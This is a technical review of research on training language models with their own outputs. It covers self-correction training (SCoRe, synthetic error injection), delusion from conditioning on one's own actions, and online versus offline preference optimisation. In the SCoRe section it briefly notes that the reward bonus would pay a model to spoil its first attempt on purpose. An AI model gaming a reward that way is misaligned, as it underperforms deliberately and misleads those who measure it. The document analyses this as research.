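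A kart that drifts to the edge of the track can steer back to the middle, where the expert's laps again cover its situation. A language model can only append tokens, so it cannot undo a mistake in the same way. If it writes "7 × 6 = 48", the 48 stays in the prefix whatever tokens come next.

An expert asked to label this prefix, as in DAgger, could either continue as if 48 were correct, producing a fluent but wrong solution, or backtrack by writing "wait, 7 × 6 is 42". How much backtracking helps depends on the kind of text. In a caption, the mistake and the correction both spoil the result, but in a worked solution where only the final answer counts, the correction just adds a few tokens. The driving analysis's u, the loss from repairing a mistake, is therefore small only in the second case. In an encyclopaedia article, a good new sentence can follow a bad one without any repair, which may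 be why He's model seemed to recover so easily.

So the driving remedy works for text only if the model learns to backtrack in writing, and ordinary text has few examples of this because people delete their mistakes before publishing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words that can signal a correction, such as "wait", "hold on" and "however", in fine-tuning datasets. In five datasets for ordinary chat models, the median example contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170. Words like "however" have other uses, so these counts overstate the number of corrections, but the difference is still very large. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) likewise attributes models' tendency to keep reasoning from a flawed step, instead of producing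 "recovery tokens", to teacher forcing.

### Training a model to correct its own first attempt

The obvious fix is to record corrections and fine-tune on them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. The model solved a problem and then received an instruction to correct any error in its solution and rewrite it, without being told whether there was an error.

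They built training data from the untrained model's own attempts. One method, STaR, kept the cases in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another, Pair-SFT, joined a wrong answer to a separate right answer to the same problem. Their on-policy method is called SCoRe. All figures are percentages of the 500 test problems:

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
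|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, plus pairs of right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Without training, asking for a correction did more harm than good. SFT mostly reduced the harm.

Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. First, the recorded mistakes came from the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changed the mistakes it made. As Pair-SFT went on, the model got better at correcting the recorded attempts and worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, the model learned to make trivial edits. It often copied its first answer unchanged, which is a safe way to imitate data in which most of the text stays the same between attempts. When the researchers added pairs in which both answers were right, the model stopped changing its answers.

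On-policy training removes the mismatch, since every first attempt comes from the current model, but it did not stop the model from copying its first answer. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward correct second attempts, both attempts improved together and the gap between them didn't grow. A model can earn full reward on the training problems by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it, so the reward doesn't favour learning to correct mistakes.

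SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards correct second attempts while a strong KL penalty holds the first attempts close to those of the starting model. The model can then improve only by changing its answer. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus, α · (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two attempts. With α = 2, for example, the totals are:

- wrong, then right: 0 + 1 + 2 = 3
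- right, then right: 1 + 1 + 0 = 2
- wrong, then wrong: 0
- right, then wrong: 1 + 0 − 2 = −1

On these numbers it would pay to spoil the first attempt on purpose, but first attempts in fact improved, from 52.6% to 60.0%.

SCoRe gained 4.4 points on its second attempt, and Pair-SFT gained 1.8. Much of that difference came from SCoRe changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. SCoRe repaired 14.5% of its wrong first attempts and Pair-SFT about 11%, a smaller advantage than one might expect from the headline comparison with the untrained model, where the change between attempts differed by 15.6 points.

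The clearest evidence that the source of the mistakes matters comes from programming experiments with an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. On a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, Pair-SFT repaired 59.8% and SCoRe 60.6%. When each model revised its own programs, SCoRe's score rose from 52.4% to 64.6%, while Pair-SFT's fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, so Pair-SFT's ability to repair another model's programs did not carry over to its own.

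Each part of the method contributed. On the mathematics problems, the gain from the second attempt fell to 2.2 points without the first stage, to 2.6 without the bonus, and to 2.2 when STaR replaced reinforcement learning in the second stage. The STaR comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of on-policy updates, but STaR also samples from the model. It samples less often than reinforcement learning does and never makes failed corrections less likely, and either difference could explain the result.

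### Practising on inserted errors

Developers of self-driving cars can teach recovery with fewer resources by shifting the camera's position in simulated training scenes and training the system to steer back into its lane. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on text in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They inserted between one and four errors into a fifth of the correct solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. After each error, they added the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They excluded the wrong steps from the loss, so the model learned to react to errors without learning to make them.

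In three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points compared with training on clean solutions. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after an error and let the model continue. The program that had inserted errors during training produced some of these errors, and a sister model trained only on clean solutions produced the others. On Sudoku, the Qwen model flagged 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the model-made ones. On multiplication, Google's Gemma model flagged 83% of the inserted errors and 20% of the model-made ones. Qwen flagged 78% of the model-made multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. Sometimes it flagged an error and then repeated it.

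The inserted errors were realistic. For at least 95% of the model-made multiplication errors that were checked, the insertion program produced exactly the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries. But it could not reproduce the link between an error and the problem on which the model makes it. A car half a metre off course has to steer back whatever pushed it there, but the cause of a model's error can also keep the model from detecting it. A model that writes "7 × 6 = 48" probably does so because it rates 48 as likely in that context, and it will still rate 48 as likely when it checks.

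This is good evidence against one substitute for on-policy training in small models, but weaker evidence for on-policy training itself, because Wu and colleagues did not train any of these models with reinforcement learning.

### Can fine-tuning on reasoning traces teach recovery?

Tsui's results seem to point the other way. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn (prefilling) and compared how often the model still reached the right answer. Fourteen models without reasoning training did 64.5% worse, on average, when the error was in their own turn, so they often had the knowledge to correct it but didn't use it.

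Tsui shrank this gap by 76% by fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a fixed set of 5,306 reasoning traces. Over 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, which suggests that it learned a general habit of checking. Without any training, adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the gap by 89%.

Larger models may have more of a habit of recovering from errors to begin with. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that two ordinary models with 70 and 72 billion parameters recovered from inserted errors about as well as an early reasoning model, QwQ 32B Preview, on one set of mathematics problems. Of the models tested, all lost meaningful accuracy except DeepSeek's R1, a much larger reasoning model.

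Reasoning models now recover from most kinds of interference. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine of them partway through a solution with wrong steps, invented facts, random characters or passages from Wikipedia. Most still reached the right answer nearly every time, including models that had learned to reason through SFT on R1's traces. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seemed to matter. Paraphrasing the reasoning removed many of them and lowered accuracy, even though the content was the same. Recovering from some kinds of noise more than tripled the length of the reasoning. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that errors in the history of the running-total task stopped causing further errors once models could think before answering.

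SFT on reasoning traces is therefore enough to teach recovery from inserted errors. But the traces come from models that developers trained on-policy with reinforcement learning, so the student learns off-policy from examples of another model recovering from its own mistakes.

It is less clear whether the student can also correct its own mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so the inserted errors were ones the models had avoided. When Tsui took errors that models had made and moved them into the user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four small models without reasoning training mainly failed to notice their errors, but even when told where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the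 problems.

Imitation also seems to pass on the habit of checking better than the judgement behind it. Von Recum and colleagues asked models to find the first wrong step in someone else's reasoning. They tested QwQ-32B, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning, and a model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's traces. The two scored about the same on arithmetic (90% and 89%), but QwQ-32B did much better on logical deduction (67% against 31%) and sorting words (53% against 31%). The models differ in more than their training method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

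## Agents that mistake their own actions for evidence

The kart left the track because it imitated its expert imperfectly, but a model can also go wrong after learning its dataset perfectly, if the expert behind the data knew something that the data do not record. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this failure auto-suggestive delusion. An expert's action is evidence about what the expert knew. When a model without that knowledge picks an action, the action provides no such evidence, but the model goes on predicting as if the expert had picked it.

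### The stock trader

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stock trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before a rise, sells before a fall and always makes a profit. The dataset records each trade and its result but not what the trader knew. Because rises and falls are equally common, half the records read "buy, profit" and half read "sell, profit".

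A model trained on these records learns that the trader buys half the time and that every trade makes a profit. Both are true of the trader, and no model could predict this trader better from the same records. But when the model itself trades, it buys or sells at random, so half its trades lose money. It still predicts a profit with certainty after every trade.

The mistake is that the model conditions on its own action, which means updating on it as if it were an observation. By Bayes' rule,

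P(rise | buy) = P(buy | rise) · P(rise) / P(buy) = 1 · 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

This is the right calculation when the trader buys. When the model buys, it should treat the purchase as an intervention, an action set from outside that carries no information about its usual causes. The notation for this is do(buy). The model's purchase does not depend on where the share is heading, so

P(rise | do(buy)) = P(rise) = 0.5

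and the chance of a profit is 0.5 as well.

The two answers can differ even if the expert is sometimes wrong. If the trader is right 80% of the time, conditioning on a purchase gives a 0.8 probability of a rise, while intervening still gives 0.5. Either way, the model can learn from the effects of its action, such as the price after it buys.

### How a random guess becomes a habit

In a single trade, the delusion distorts only the model's forecast, but over several steps it changes what the model does. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five levers, where one lever pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The imitator sees only the pulls and payouts.

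Suppose the imitator first pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. Losing is three times as likely if another lever is best, so the odds that lever 3 is best should fall to a third of what they were. But an imitator that treats its own pull as evidence also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to pull a lever when it is the best. The odds therefore double (6 × 1/3 = 2), and the probability that lever 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%. If the imitator had treated the pull as an intervention, the probability would have fallen to 8%.

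Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. Two of the three conditioning imitators settled on a wrong lever, and one pulled it 19 times and got five payouts. All three intervening imitators ended up mostly pulling the best lever.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar game for 2,000 steps, with 100 trials at each setting of the expert's error rate and the noise in the feedback. At some settings, the conditioning imitator repeated its first random choice for the whole run, and so was right one time in five. A small change in the error rate or the noise could decide whether it got stuck like this or matched the expert. It got stuck at fewer settings when the expert made more mistakes, which makes sense because a careless expert's choices are weaker evidence about the best lever. The intervening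 imitator matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Both imitators computed their choices by Bayes' rule from known probabilities, rather than with a trained network, and differed only in how they treated their own past actions.

Swamy and colleagues also trained networks on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The expert could see a target speed, but the learner was told only whether it was running too fast or too slow. A learner needs some memory to work out the target from this feedback. Yet behaviour cloning did worse when given the last five steps than when given only the current one, because it tended to repeat its previous action. DAgger showed no such sharp decline. Engineers working on self-driving cars had already reported that models trained by imitation kept repeating their last steering or braking command.

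### Why more data does not help, and what does

A larger model trained on more of the trader's records would only become more certain that purchases make a profit, because the purchases in those records did. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset containing every possible sequence would not be enough, because its frequencies come from an expert who knew the hidden fact. A training program also can't test the model's own choices against the records. If the model sells where the trader bought, the record contains no result for that sale. Using a record that begins with a sale would not help, because the trader made that sale knowing that the price was about to fall. To get the right answer from records alone, researchers would have to add assumptions about what the expert knew.

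This argument for on-policy data differs from the one about compounding error. Ortega and colleagues note that DAgger's advantage over plain imitation shrinks as the student gets better at predicting the expert, and disappears if the student can predict the expert exactly. But when a fact is hidden from the student, the bias remains however capable the student is.

The problem doesn't arise when nothing hidden influences both the expert's actions and their results. If the records included the trader's forecast and the model could see it too, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer. The problem is small when the model's observations soon reveal the hidden fact. This applies to a language model answering questions about a document in its prompt, since whoever wrote the example answers had the same document.

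Where the problem does arise, Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure close to DAgger, using an expert who knows the hidden fact. The model learns to predict the expert's actions, but the history contains the model's own actions. They prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way learns to treat its past actions as interventions.

Douglas and colleagues show that the model doesn't need the expert if it can see the real results of its own actions. About half of the model's purchases lose money, so a model retrained on them learns that a purchase makes a profit about half the time. The results have to come from the world, because if the model writes "buy, profit" itself and then trains on that text, its predicted probability of profit stays at 1. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model's output can end up in its own training data and confirm its biases in this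 way.

The model could also learn this from someone else's trades if that person bought and sold on the toss of a coin, because those trades too are independent of where the share price is heading. A model's own trades are a convenient source of such data, and in longer tasks they also cover the situations the model gets into.

### The three-card game

Douglas and colleagues describe a related failure, predictor-policy incoherence, which requires no hidden fact about the world. The model is wrong about its own later moves, and chooses its first move as if the average player in the data would make the rest.

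The failure occurs in a common method for turning a predictor into an agent. Researchers put a marker for the result at the start of each recorded game and train the model to predict the moves that follow. To make the model play, they supply the win marker and sample moves that a winner would be likely to make.

In the three-card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and a sequence that starts with a diamond but contains a heart always loses.

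Suppose everyone in the dataset plays at random. Of every eight players, four start with a diamond, and one of them plays two more and wins. The other four start with a heart, and two of them win. One winner in three started with a diamond, so the model, conditioned on winning, plays a diamond first with probability 1/3. A random player does so half the time, so conditioning on winning makes the model's first card worse.

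The 1/3 is correct for the people in the data. But every winner who started with a diamond played two more, so after starting with a diamond the conditioned model would also play two more and win every time. Its first choice instead reflects the random players' one-in-four chance of winning after a diamond.

Suppose the conditioned model now plays, and we retrain it on the games it wins. In six games, it starts with a diamond twice and wins both, and it starts with a heart four times and wins two. Half its wins started with a diamond, so the retrained model plays a diamond first with probability 1/2. A diamond start keeps winning twice as often as a heart start, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond start, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1.

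| Player | Diamond first | Games won | Incoherence at the first card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1/2 | 3/8 | 0.057 |
| Conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.059 |
| Retrained once | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.057 |
| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.044 |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 9/10 | 0.028 |
| Retrained four times | 8/9 | 17/18 | 0.016 |

The last column gives the KL divergence, in nats, between a player's actions and the actions in its winning games, KL(winning games‖player). Douglas and colleagues define a policy's incoherence as the sum of these divergences over all situations in the game. Incoherence is zero when selecting for wins no longer changes the policy.

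Only the source of the games changes between rounds, while the feedback and the loss stay the same. Imitating the random players' wins again would leave the first card at 1/3 no matter how long training continued. The game is therefore clearer evidence for on-policy data than most language model experiments.

This example counts against only one way of using fixed data. The random games already contain the evidence that three diamonds always win. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that values each move by the best result obtainable after it, could find the strategy from those games without playing any new ones. And if the dataset included some skilled players and labeled them, the model could condition on skill as well as on winning. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models need careful prompting, which fits the simulator view that a prompt selects a character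 for the model to play.

### The convergence theorem

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind converges to an optimal policy under the following conditions:

- The game has a fixed starting state and finitely many states, actions and steps.
- The model can see the full state, and each choice depends only on that state.
- The result is a win or a loss, decided at the end by the final state and action (possibly with some chance involved).
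- The starting policy gives every action in every state some probability.

The theorem also treats each round as exact, as if the model had played unlimited games and fitted its wins perfectly.

For a game with a single move, the proof is short. Selecting wins multiplies each action's probability by its chance of winning, so after k rounds

π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) · P(win | a)^k

In every round, an action that is half as likely to win as the best action loses half its weight relative to that action. Equally good actions keep their original proportions. For longer games, the proof applies this reasoning to the last move and works backwards, because the value of an early move settles only after the later moves have settled.

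Incoherence therefore tends to zero, but it doesn't have to fall in every round. At the first card in the table, it rises slightly before it falls.

In practice, the last condition may be the hardest to satisfy. A starting model that wins one game in a million will need millions of games before it has any wins to learn from. The theorem also covers only games with no hidden facts. Douglas and colleagues argue separately that one round of retraining on real results is enough to correct delusion, and they work this out for a single hidden observation.

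### The padlock and tic-tac-toe experiments

To test the repair for delusion, Douglas and colleagues built a padlock with 15 switches. The lock opened when all the switches matched a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. Each game started with the switches in random positions, and the player flipped one per turn. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so they needed at most 15 flips.

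A small transformer trained on these games could learn the ten fixed digits but not the other five. It also learned that a late switch is correct once an expert has flipped it. When the model played, it flipped late switches more or less at random and then predicted that the lock would open. The researchers next trained it on its own games, labelling the ones where the lock stayed shut as failures.

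Delusion here is the KL divergence between the model's predicted probability that the lock would open and the correct one. It fell from 1.386 to 0.177. If the model's distribution comes first in the divergence, a model that was certain the lock would open when the true chance was one in four would score 1.386. The share of padlocks the model opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained from scratch on random flips opened 0.05%, so most of the skill came from the expert games.

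The model's forecasts of its own success improved about eightfold, while its success stayed the same. An agent that sets the ten known switches and then flips each of the other five once tries 6 of the 32 possible combinations of those five, which would open the lock 19% of the time. The retrained model opened it 17% of the time, so it probably had not learned to search much more than that, although Douglas and colleagues expected it to try more combinations.

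The researchers give no delusion score for the model trained on random flips, which would be a useful control because those flips were as independent of the code as a model's own. If the model trained on random flips also made sensible forecasts, the benefit would come from seeing uninformed attempts and their results, whether or not the model made the attempts itself.

For incoherence, they used tic-tac-toe. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters learned from all 255,168 possible games. The researchers conditioned it on winning, had it play 10,000 games against a random opponent and trained it on the records, then repeated the process. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. The figures are averages over four repetitions of the experiment:

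| Conditioned on winning | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model played better, as the theory predicts, and most of the gain came in the first round. It even improved when moving second, although it had moved first in every game it was retrained on. But incoherence fell and then rose, and for the player moving first it ended slightly higher than it began. Two rounds are too few to test a claim about the limit, so this doesn't contradict the theorem, but the experiment provides no evidence that the better play came from lower incoherence. Douglas and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on 10,000 of another player's winning games, which would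 have shown how much of the gain came from extra training on good games.

Of the two failures, incoherence shows more clearly, in formal terms, how a model can learn about itself from its own samples. Whether a diamond is a good first card depends on who plays the next two, and after retraining, the model's choice reflects how it will play them. By contrast, what the model learns in the padlock example applies to any player who doesn't know the code. Neither result requires the model to represent itself as the author of its moves, because a model trained only on its own games can learn the right frequencies without distinguishing its moves from anyone else's.

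### Do language models have these failures?

Language models seem likely to mistake their own outputs for evidence, because they learn from people who write from knowledge that their text does not spell out. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so once the model has written its guess, it may treat the guess as a fact and build on it. As Ortega and colleagues point out, a model in a conversation would need to treat its own tokens as interventions and the user's as observations. Training by plain prediction doesn't distinguish the two. But the chat format marks whose turn it is, and G. and Lindsey found that chat models respond differently to their own text.

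Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to future work. Nobody appears to have measured delusion or incoherence in one since, though several studies come close.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked again, adding advice from a fictitious second model and either showing or hiding Gemma's first answer. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer. Its own guess contained no new information about the city, so this looks much like the Maxwell case. But a chat model may also have learned to be consistent for other reasons, and the researchers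 did not compare models before and after on-policy training.

Researchers could test this more directly by asking a model questions whose answers it can't know, letting it guess, and measuring how much each guess raises its confidence. They could then train one copy of the model on its own guesses, marked right or wrong, and another copy on a different model's guesses, marked the same way.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, compared models before and after such training, on gambling machines like Ortega's. A Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if its reward was low. In histories with up to ten repetitions, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts lowered the share of such choices from 70% to 35%. This resembles the imitator stuck on lever 3 but is probably a different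 failure. A random policy had generated the histories, so the model was copying frequent actions that it had not chosen itself. Also, a model with 27 billion parameters made such choices only 14% of the time, whereas a larger model should be no less prone to mistaking its own actions for evidence.

Schmied and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on games played by a standard algorithm, and the model then did about as well as the algorithm. Ortega's analysis predicts this, because the algorithm bases its choices only on payouts that the model can also see.

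In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, earlier errors made later ones more likely. This looks more like a mistake about the author. In text by other people, a run of errors is good evidence that the writer is careless and will make more. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to drifting towards a personality that makes mistakes. The effect was absent in models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering, and they offer two possible explanations. The training may have made the models aim for success instead of likely text, or the models may have paid less attention to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also reduced the problem in models without this training, so on-policy training may not be the reason it was absent.

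Some training methods now use hidden knowledge deliberately. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) review methods in which one model plays both teacher and student. The student solves a problem, and the teacher, which has also seen the solution, scores each token the student wrote. Ortega and colleagues proposed a similar procedure, in which an informed expert comments on an uninformed learner's actions. The method can match ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, but Robert and Qader report that it can also teach the student shortcuts that depend on the missing solution, and that follow-up studies found losses of up to 17% in reasoning models. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that such training can suppress checking and self-correction. One likely reason is that a teacher that has seen the solution has little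 need to check anything, just as the padlock experts never had to search for the code.

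## Preference training with fresh or fixed answers

In the padlock game, each attempt added new information because the lock either opened or stayed shut. Preference training usually has no such outside check. People compare pairs of answers once, and all later feedback comes from those comparisons. It is therefore less obvious why a model would benefit from writing new answers during training.

Developers can use the comparisons in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The language model then writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. Offline methods such as DPO and IPO leave out the reward model and train the language model directly on the recorded pairs. These methods are simpler and need less compute, and by 2024 they had become so popular that researchers questioned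 whether the online step was worth the extra complexity and compute. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran the experiment that shaped the later debate.

### One loss, two sources of answers

Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss for both kinds of training. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, let

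h = ln( π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ) − ln( π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) )

Here π₀ is the model before preference training, so h measures how much training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one. The loss is

( h − 1/(2β) )²

where a larger β keeps the model closer to π₀. (Tang and colleagues print the target as β/2, but their description of β fits 1/(2β), the form in the original IPO loss.) With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5. If training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 1 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 1, then h is 2 and the loss is 9.

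The loss depends only on the difference. It is also zero if the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 3 and the rejected answer's falls by 8.

A "golden" model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, stood in for human raters. It relabelled the pairs in four public datasets, one of summaries and three of chatbot answers. The chatbot datasets were collected to study helpfulness, harmlessness and general preference, the last from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models. In the offline runs, a model with 770 million parameters trained on these pairs. In the online runs, the same model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a preference model of the same size, trained on the golden labels, picked the better one. The online and offline runs therefore differed in their labels as well as their answers, and the online labels were less reliable because they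 came from an imitation of the golden model.

Tang and colleagues compared the two methods using models that had moved equally far from π₀, as measured by KL(π‖π₀). They used this distance to measure how much each model had been optimised, and did not equalise computation, although online training takes more. Both methods optimise an imperfect stand-in for the golden model's preferences, so as a model moves away from π₀, its answers first get better and then get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Comparing two runs at arbitrary stopping points could therefore be misleading.

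The golden model then compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed, strong baseline. At the same KL divergence, online models generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The advantage was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Tang and colleagues tried different learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline runs but used a single setting online, so poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

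### Five explanations for the gap

To test whether online training works better just because it shows the model a greater variety of answers, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and used the pairs as a fixed dataset. Training on the pairs in the order the online run used them reproduces that run, because a model with the same starting parameters receives the same updates. Training on them in random order did little better than training on the original dataset, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came much closer to online training. The shuffled pairs had the same answers and labels, so variety could not explain the gap on the other datasets. Shuffling removed the match between each pair and the model's state when it trained on that pair. Light shuffling did not hurt performance but heavier shuffling did, so the match did not have to be exact.

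Tang and colleagues also tested whether low-quality answers in the datasets explained offline training's weaker results. They had the fully trained online model write both answers in every pair, and the golden model labelled them. A new model trained offline on these better answers improved only slightly on π₀ and ended up far worse than the online model. In theory, offline training should produce a model somewhat better than the one that wrote the data. The theory may have failed here because it assumes that the data cover every possible answer. Pairs with at least one answer from π₀ worked better, and a large difference in quality between the two answers did not help on its own.

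A model trained with IPO can also classify which of two answers is better, by picking the one whose probability has risen more (or fallen less) relative to π₀. Offline models picked the same answer as the golden model on 60–70% of the pairs in the dataset, while online models did so on slightly under half. Yet the online models wrote better answers. Among the offline models, too, classification accuracy was almost unrelated to win rate.

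In every run, the preferred answers in the dataset became less likely over time, most of all in offline runs. The loss allows this because it depends on the difference between the two answers in a pair. An offline model can widen that difference by making both answers less likely, provided the rejected one falls further. The lost probability may move to answers that appear in no pair and that nobody has judged. In online training, the model will soon write any answer that gains probability, so the preference model can give it a low score.

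If comparing two answers causes the gap, a loss without a comparison should remove it. Tang and colleagues tried one that applies SFT to the better answer in each pair and ignores the worse one. Online training still did better on two of three datasets, but training on the online pairs in shuffled order now worked as well as the online run itself. With this loss, having the right answers was enough, whatever their order. At least in these experiments, then, the need for fresh answers was tied to training against bad answers. That makes sense if a model gains little from suppressing answers it has already stopped writing.

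Larger models did not eliminate the gap either. With policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, training on shuffled online data came closer to matching online training on two of three tasks. The gap between online training and training on the original dataset shrank more slowly, and Tang and colleagues could not tell whether it would ever close.

They concluded that on-policy sampling is fundamental to aligning models. They reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, using models that were small even for 2024, and did not identify how the model's own samples help.

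### Why fresh answers should not help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) presents that omission as a puzzle. The reward model is trained on the same human comparisons that an offline method would use, and its scores for new answers add no new human judgments. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. Training a reward model and then sampling from the language model should therefore do no better than training on the comparisons directly.

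Swamy and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions it is exactly that. They use the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which an answer y₁ beats y₂ with probability

σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r is the reward. An offline method can use the language model's own log-probability as the reward, r(y) = ln π(y | x), and choose the policy that makes the recorded preferences most likely. The online route fits a separate reward model to the same preferences. It then looks for the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy, where the entropy term favours varied answers.

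The theorem states that both routes end at the same policy if three assumptions hold:

- The reward model can represent the same reward functions as the language model's log-probabilities, no more and no fewer.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- There is no reference model π₀ to stay close to.

The proof uses the known result that the policy maximising reward r plus entropy gives each answer y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). By the first assumption, the fitted reward is the log-probability of some policy. Exponentiating it gives that policy's probabilities, so reinforcement learning returns the same policy, which is also the one that fits the preferences best.

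For example, suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and people prefer A 80% of the time. The best-fitting reward model gives A a reward ln 4 (about 1.39) higher than B's, because σ(ln 4) = 0.8. Reinforcement learning then makes A four times as likely as B, so A has a probability of 80% and B 20%. The offline method gets the same probabilities by directly fitting a policy in which ln π(A) − ln π(B) = ln 4.

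A second theorem extends the result to DPO, which does use π₀, but it also requires that the language model can represent the best policy. Both theorems hold regardless of how many comparisons there are or which answers are compared.

Swamy and colleagues also considered a method that pairs a human-written answer, always marked as better, with one from the model, always marked as worse. They proved that, for a simple version of its loss, the average update is the same as in SFT. Making all of a model's own samples less likely has no effect on average, because its probabilities must still sum to one. The model's own samples can therefore help here only if something distinguishes the good ones from the bad.

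In practice, the gap appeared even when the researchers nearly met the assumptions. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same parameters as the policy, with one added layer, and was trained on the same human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and training used the ones that the reward model ranked best and worst. The number of updates and all other settings matched those of offline DPO. When GPT-4o evaluated the summaries, the online model's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline model's across the amounts of human data they tested. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons.

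These online models drew their samples only once, at the start of a round, and that was already enough to produce a gap.

### A judge is simpler to learn than a writer

Swamy and colleagues showed that several explanations for the gap were wrong or incomplete. Both methods used the same optimiser and the same penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If extra samples made the search for a good policy easier, nearly tripling the number of prompts should have helped, but it barely did. The reward model's ability to learn from more varied data didn't explain the gap either, since an online round still helped when all the training pairs came from a single model.

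They did find that reward models predicted preferences in held-out pairs more accurately than policies used as judges did. Tang and colleagues had seen the same difference. This difference is surprising because the two kinds of model were almost identical networks trained on the same pairs.

They favour a generation-verification gap as the explanation, meaning that checking an answer can be much simpler than producing one. In a maze, for instance, a judge only has to learn that a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall beats one that doesn't, while a walker has to learn which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model scores a finished text, while a language model's probability for the next token has to reflect everything that might follow.

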